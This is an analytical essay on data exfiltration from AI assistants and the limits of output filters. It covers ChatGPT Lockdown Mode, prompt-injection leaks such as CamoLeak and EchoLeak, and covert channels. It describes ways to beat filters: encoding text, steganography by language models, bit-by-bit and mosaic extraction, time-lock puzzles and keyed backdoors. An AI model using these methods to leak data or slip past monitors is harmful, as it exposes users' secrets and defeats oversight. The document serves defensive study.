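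Disabling a list of features guarantees only that data won't leave through those features, and only if each one is completely off. Someone with secrets to protect wants a guarantee that data won't leave at all. That requires the list to include every route, which nobody can confirm by reading it, and a complete list may become incomplete whenever the company adds a feature. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, told The Hacker News in *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) that AI security controls "are only as strong as the wider application environment around them."

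Lockdown Mode would be safer if it used an allowlist for features, as is done for web addresses, instead of a list of features to block. OpenAI would allow a feature only after checking it for outbound requests, so every new feature would be off until then. Under this rule, the preview would have been unavailable in Lockdown Mode until a review, which might or might not have found the flaw. Users would have had to wait longer for a convenient feature, but people who choose Lockdown Mode have already accepted greater inconvenience.

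An organisation can also enforce the limit outside ChatGPT. A company firewall could stop the desktop app from contacting anything except OpenAI's servers, whichever feature made the request. That would probably have blocked the direct route to the researchers' server in the pop-up attack. It would not have blocked the leak from the container, which happened on OpenAI's machines, and it would fail if any permitted server forwarded requests, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports similar advice from Check Point, which urges organisations to consider the applications, runtimes and connectors around a model as well as the model.

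Two flaws in one year don't show that removal works badly. Suppose that each feature with a possible route to the network has a 5% chance of containing an undiscovered hole, and that the holes are independent. With *n* such features, the chance of at least one hole is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

With 12 features the chance is about 46%, and with 4 it is about 19%. The figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is unrealistic, since two of the flaws reported in autumn 2026 were in the same preview. But the calculation shows why switching off most routes is worthwhile even when nobody can be sure the rest are safe, though the remaining risk can be substantial. Duggan advises organisations to record Lockdown Mode as a reduction in risk, not a guarantee, which fits OpenAI's own description.

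Failures of removal are also easier to fix permanently than failures of detection. After OpenAI removed the pop-up permissions, attackers could not regain them by rewording the attack, but a classifier trained to catch one malicious email may still miss the next.

### Who would accept the loss

Removing a kind of output can barely affect some people and severely disrupt others, depending on what they used it for. Duggan lists the number of people who had Lockdown Mode on as unknown, so there is no direct measure of how many think the added security is worth the loss.

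Programmers can still use ChatGPT to write code in Lockdown Mode, and Codex keeps whatever network access they have given it. They lose Canvas previews that depend on outside material, such as packages from the web. OpenAI warns that these previews may never finish loading without network access. Enterprise workspaces already block Canvas's network access by default, which suggests that OpenAI expects many companies to manage without it.

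People who make pictures also keep most of what they need. They can still generate images and upload their own, but ChatGPT can't find reference pictures on the web for them. People who use ChatGPT mainly for research lose far more: current web pages, deep research and the agent that carries out tasks online.

Removing all code or all images would affect some users much more than others. A programming assistant would be of little use without code, and an illustrator has no use for an image tool without images, but a researcher who wants summaries might hardly notice either loss. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat, which probably inconvenienced few users because programmers mostly use it for text.

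A rough calculation shows who should accept such a loss. Let *u* be the share of chats that need a removed feature, *v* the value lost in each of those chats, *p* the chance that a chat leaks private data, *r* the share of leaks that the removal prevents, and *L* the cost of a leak. The removal is worth having if

*rpL* > *uv*

Suppose one chat in five needs a removed feature, and doing without it wastes $10 of the user's time. The removal then costs an average of $2 per chat. Suppose it also prevents 80% of leaks. A lawyer for whom a leak would cost $1,000,000 should accept the removal if more than one chat in 400,000 would otherwise leak. Someone for whom a leak would cost $1,000 should accept it only if more than one chat in 400 would.

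Nobody knows the real value of *p*, but it is much higher for a person whom attackers have singled out. This difference supports OpenAI's decision to make the mode optional. In a post that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended the mode for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle. He wrote that "the tradeoff is worthwhile" for these users.

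The option to turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat further reduces the inconvenience. A market analyst who reads confidential accounts in the morning and the day's news in the afternoon could leave the mode on for the first chat and turn it off for the second. This works only if the second chat can't reach the accounts through memory or a connected app, and only if the analyst remembers which chat is which. The assistant can't turn the mode off itself, but a prompt injection could make it tell the user that a chart will appear once the mode is off.

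## Determined attackers: how much can pass through what is left

Lockdown Mode removes several ways of sending data but leaves ordinary text, which can replace almost anything a filter takes away. Many people who can't get a program or picture from a chatbot will give up or accept a substitute, but a determined attacker knows how the filter works, or learns by testing it, and adapts until something gets through.

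### Sending anything as text

The argument that such a person will always succeed goes like this:

1. Software can write any program, picture or recording as text.
2. The chatbot can still send text.
3. Someone or something at the far end can turn the text back into the original.
4. So removing code, images and audio cannot stop a chatbot from sending them.

Any computer file can be converted to text. A file is a series of bits, and email programs routinely convert attachments into letters, digits and a couple of symbols. Each character is one of 64, so it carries 6 bits, and a 300-kilobyte picture becomes 400,000 characters. That is far too long for a typical reply, but a short program would fit easily.

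Nearly every product also keeps text, because a chatbot is of little use without it. The weak point is decoding, which depends on the attacker.

A user who wants malware can almost always decode the reply, because the user chose the encoding. If the filter looks for brackets and programming keywords, the user can ask for the program with its letters scrambled by a set rule, then unscramble them. A second model can help with the decoding, just as it can help turn pseudocode into code.

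An outsider is in a much worse position because they can't see the employee's screen, even if their email gets the assistant to write the budget total in code. An encoded script does no harm on that screen either, since the browser displays the characters without decoding them. Removing the routes out of the chat window therefore works well against an outsider with no accomplice. In CamoLeak, the attacker did the decoding at their own end and received nothing to decode once GitHub turned off images.

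The outsider has a better chance if the reply goes beyond the employee. The assistant might post it as a comment on a public page, the employee might publish it in a report, or another agent might decode the text and run it. In any of these cases, the reply can reach something that decodes it without the employee meaning to help.

How much a compromised model can get past the filter depends on whether the person who installed the backdoor can see the replies. If that person is also the user, they can easily decode the hidden message. Otherwise they have to wait for a reply to become public, but they can make the message very hard to notice. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (2025) describes how a language model can hide one text inside a different text with the same number of tokens. A reader needs the model and a secret prompt to recover the original.

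### Lampson's confinement problem

Long before chatbots, Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program might do its job properly while also leaking the data to the program's owner, and the customer usually wouldn't notice. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

One of Lampson's examples is the customer's bill. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so a dishonest program could encode the customer's data in the amount charged. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information. He called a channel covert if it was "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on the speed of other programs sharing the machine.

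In principle, the customer can block both kinds of channel by deciding what goes into them. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, so that the program can't influence it. This doesn't work for a chatbot's reply, since someone who could decide the reply in advance wouldn't need the chatbot. For covert channels, Lampson suggested the easier alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting how much they can carry. He also noted that a restricted form of bill would carry only "a few bits or tens of bits".

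### Counting the bits

Channel capacity is the number of bits that a permitted kind of output can carry. If the sender can choose among *N* outputs, and the receiver can tell them apart, each choice carries

log₂ *N* bits

A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit and a choice among eight answers carries 3 bits, and the bits add up over repeated answers. The table shows how many of each output an attacker would need to send a 256-bit encryption key, a common size.

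| Permitted output | Possible choices | Bits in each | Number needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| One of 64 images | 64 | 6 | 43 |
| One of 256 images | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| A chart with ten bars in any order | 3,628,800 | 21.8 | 12 |
| 2,000 characters of English | | about 2,000 | 1 |

CamoLeak used one image for each letter and symbol, so it was close to the 64-image row. The figure for English comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated that printed English carries roughly 1 bit per character (Sivan and Tsodyks, 2024, *Information Theory of Meaningful Communication*). The number is low because English is predictable. Shannon had people guess the next letter in a text, and a letter that anyone could guess adds almost no information.

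Language models can now play the same guessing game, with similar results. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average equivalent to 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character.

This unpredictability, or entropy, also limits how much data ordinary text can hide. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a perfectly secret hiding method can't carry more bits per unit of length than the entropy of the text around it. So 2,000 characters that look exactly like normal English could hide at most about 2,000 bits, or nearly eight keys. A reply to a narrow question might hide less, because fewer wordings would make sense. An attacker who doesn't mind a suspicious-looking reply could fit 12,000 bits into the same space using the 64-character encoding.

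A limit on capacity protects large secrets better than small ones. A mailbox of 10 million characters holds roughly 10 million bits, so even at 2,000 bits a reply, stealing it would take 5,000 replies. A key would fit in one reply. Some valuable secrets, such as whether a company will accept a takeover offer, are a single bit.

### Reducing what text can hide

Attackers can hide data in text in several ways. *Innamark* (2025) mentions methods that shift words or change fonts, swap in synonyms, or use invisible or look-alike characters. Software can remove invisible characters without affecting what people read, but it can't remove every choice of words that could hide data.

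Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a system that cleans an agent's outgoing messages and measures how much hidden data survives. If *X* is the bit that the attacker hid and *Y* is the bit that the receiver recovered, the leftover capacity is their mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))]

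Here *p* is how often a value, or a pair of values, occurs. The result is 0 if the receiver does no better than guessing, and 1 if the receiver recovers every bit and the two values are equally common.

With the default settings, the system reduced the capacity for hidden data by 60.2% on average across the text methods tested. It destroyed data hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters and the order of items in structured data. It flagged data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded text, but let all of it through because removing it might also damage legitimate tables and attachments. With every measure switched on, no hidden data got through.

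That is a good result against the listed methods, but Metere wrote both the attacks and the defence, and works for the company behind the system. The synonym step replaces each word in a known group with one standard choice, so an attacker who knows the groups can pick words outside them. A stronger option is to have a second model reword the entire message. Metere did not include this option in the measurements, and warns that instructions in the message might subvert the second model.

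Rewording also has to preserve the meaning, and the meaning can carry data. If the assistant recommends one of eight restaurants, its choice carries 3 bits regardless of wording. Metere acknowledges that one bit can always leak, because an agent can either send a message or stay silent.

If the developer knows exactly which secrets to protect, a filter can search replies for them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter that checked replies against a fixed set of secret values let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence it tested eventually failed. This is strong evidence that such a filter is worth having. But the filter matches particular strings of characters, so it would miss a password written backwards unless the developer had also listed that version.

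### Can a filter block a meaning?

Some filters try to block what a reply means in any wording, such as instructions for tax fraud. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on the output can do this reliably. They first apply Rice's theorem, which also rules out a perfect virus detector, and then add a second argument that works even for replies of limited length:

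1. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it.
2. The model can apply any reversible encoding that the user describes.
3. The filter has no way to know which encodings the user can reverse.
4. For any harmless reply, such as a pancake recipe, some reversible encoding turns a forbidden text into exactly that recipe.
5. The filter therefore can't be sure that the recipe is harmless. The same is true of every other reply, so it must allow everything or nothing.

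The argument is valid, but the pancake recipe shows why it matters less in practice than it seems. To set up an encoding that turns a specific forbidden text into a specific recipe, the user would normally need to have the forbidden text already, so the recipe would tell them nothing new. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that a real attacker would need an encoding, such as encryption, that works on a text nobody has seen yet.

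Encrypted text usually looks like random characters, which a filter could block, but the attacker might hide it in ordinary prose. The model also has to encrypt the text correctly. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make arithmetic mistakes but could avoid them by using a code interpreter. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) proved that a model that writes token by token with little private working memory can't perform some standard cryptographic tasks without outside help. Removing a chatbot's code interpreter may therefore make strong encryption harder for it, though it could still do a simple scramble.

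Glukhov and colleagues also show that a filter can fail even if it permits only two replies. The user lets one reply stand for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for the forbidden text one bit at a time. A 2,000-byte program has 16,000 bits, so this would take 16,000 questions, and the model would have to work out the same program each time without a mistake. At 100 questions a day, the process would take 160 days, giving the provider plenty of time to notice.

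A faster approach is to ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and assemble them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. A filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect what the parts are for. But the user has to know how the parts fit together, and someone who knows that may not need much help.

The theorem about encodings covers filters that read only the reply. It doesn't apply to filters that also read the request, where the user may have described the encoding, or to filters that examine the model's internal workings. Glukhov and colleagues doubt that either kind would be reliable, since a request can contain a complicated program whose effect is hard to predict. Still, a provider has good reason to check requests for instructions to disguise the answer.

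### Filters weaker than the model

A filter usually has to be much cheaper to run than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that an attacker could exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The version they use involves squaring a number *r* over and over, *t* times in all, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

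*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Whoever made *n* by multiplying two large primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter doesn't have time to solve it and can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. The attack works only if innocent prompts vary enough to hide a puzzle in, and if the model was built to look for puzzles and follow the requests inside them.

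No ordinary chatbot behaves like that, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct may seem contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, a thief used a weakness that had seemed theoretical to take more than $60 million from programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

Their result for output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For any model, they construct another that takes about as long to run, and no efficient filter can tell its harmful replies from the original's harmless ones. This depends on an unusual definition of harm. A "harmfulness oracle", which stands for how things turn out in the world, determines whether a reply is harmful by solving a puzzle that would take any practical filter far too long. That definition might fit a business plan whose bad effects emerge only after someone carries it out.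 It is less relevant to a smuggled program, because the recipient couldn't solve the puzzle either.

A shared key would be more practical than a puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove that an attacker with the right key can hide requests from any prompt filter that runs in a feasible time, if the model cooperates. A backdoored model could cooperate this way. Rewriting every prompt before the model receives it may not help either, because the attacker can hide the request in a watermark that survives the rewriting.

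Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that such filters fail for some models. A company that runs a stranger's model should worry more about these results than one that trained its own and has good reason to trust the training.

### Perfect filters and good ones

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any text of any length, a filter can be perfect only when some algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. No algorithm can do this for a ban on programs that would ever do a particular harmful thing, though one can for a ban on listed phrases.

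If replies have a maximum length, a perfect filter always exists in principle, because it could be a finite list of forbidden replies, although it may be impossible for anyone to write that list. Amer and colleagues assume that the forbidden texts are fixed. Glukhov and colleagues also considered replies of limited length, but they let the forbidden texts depend on what the reader can decode, so the two results do not contradict each other.

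Neither result means that filters must often be wrong. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and hardly ever blocks anything else. It could permit the harmless replies in a large enough set of common ones and block the rest. Finding that filter may be very hard, and a low average error offers little comfort if attackers choose the cases it gets wrong. If a share *α* of uses are attacks, a share *σ* of those succeed, and each success costs at least *λ*, the average loss per use is at least

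*ασλ*

If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the average loss is $5 per use, even if the filter makes no mistakes on the other uses.

Amer and colleagues recommend controlling an agent's actions, where possible, rather than judging its text. Software that sees every action and can block any of them can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions, because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. Like a sandbox, it can't stop a user from running the agent's text elsewhere.

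### Short answers from a fixed list

A developer can avoid much of this by giving up free text. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered an extreme case, a superintelligent AI that would gain the most reward by escaping confinement. Even an oracle, their term for an AI that can only answer questions, might persuade people to release it, so they proposed a low-bandwidth version that chooses from a list of answers its designers believe to be safe. The strictest version can answer only yes or no.

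Such an oracle could still be useful. In one example, it picks the company whose shares will do best over the next week from a list of *n* companies. Its reward depends on where its choice actually ranks:

reward = (*n* − rank) / (*n* − 1)

The best choice earns 1 and the worst earns 0. One difficulty is that the answer can influence the result, since investors may buy whatever the oracle names.

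Safe answers can also become dangerous when people combine them. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could get half of the answer from each of two oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this safe only if people can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a harmful message. An oracle's reward must also depend only on its current answer, so that it gains nothing from spreading a message across several answers.

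An attacker can still make a short answer wrong. If an assistant can only approve or reject payments, they need to influence just one bit of its output to get a fraudulent payment approved.

Glukhov and colleagues suggest a less severe restriction, in which the model chooses from approved templates. An email summary might read "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]", with the details stored separately. A provider could check every template in advance, but checking every possible sequence of templates could take far too much work. In principle, an attacker could also still extract text one bit at a time, since that method needs only two templates.

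### Restricting what agents tell each other

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested how much such limits reduce an assistant's usefulness. They split an assistant into a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted material such as emails, and a privileged agent, which takes the actions. The quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. It can also store text for the user to read, as long as the privileged agent never reads it.

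They built three assistants this way:

- A shopping assistant turned each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged agent used the median scores.
- A calendar assistant reduced the other person's emails to a list of suggested time slots.
- A bug-fixing assistant turned each bug report into a category, an estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of file numbers and line numbers to examine.

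Jacob and colleagues compared these assistants with ordinary versions on 500 shopping requests, 100 simulated pairs of people arranging meetings, and 180 real software bugs. The shopping and scheduling assistants used GPT-4o, and the bug fixer used GPT-5.2.

| Assistant | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks that worked, ordinary | Attacks that worked, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
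| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction didn't noticeably hurt performance in shopping and scheduling, where a few numbers or time slots give the agent most of what it needs. The bug fixer succeeded about a third less often, probably because a written report often includes details about the problem that line numbers can't convey. Designing the format also took a lot of trial and error.

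The zeros are less informative than they look, because each test used a single fixed attack message. The design is a better reason for confidence, because the privileged agent never receives the attacker's words. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain an instruction. A long enough number can encode any text, though, so they keep lists short to prevent such decoding.

Even a short list can hold a lot of information. In a project with 2,048 files of 1,024 lines each, one entry in the bug fixer's list can carry about 34 bits: 11 for the file, 20 for the first and last lines, and 3 for a label for the entry's role. Eight entries could therefore carry a 256-bit key. This capacity doesn't endanger the privileged agent as long as it treats the numbers only as places to look, but it would matter if an attacker could read the list.

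False information can also pass through in the permitted format. A seller could post fake reviews to raise a product's score, although one fake among many would have little effect on a median score. A misleading bug report could send the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem from prompt injection.

The restriction applies only to what passes between the two agents. The bug fixer still writes ordinary code at the end, so a user who wanted malware could ask the privileged agent for it directly.
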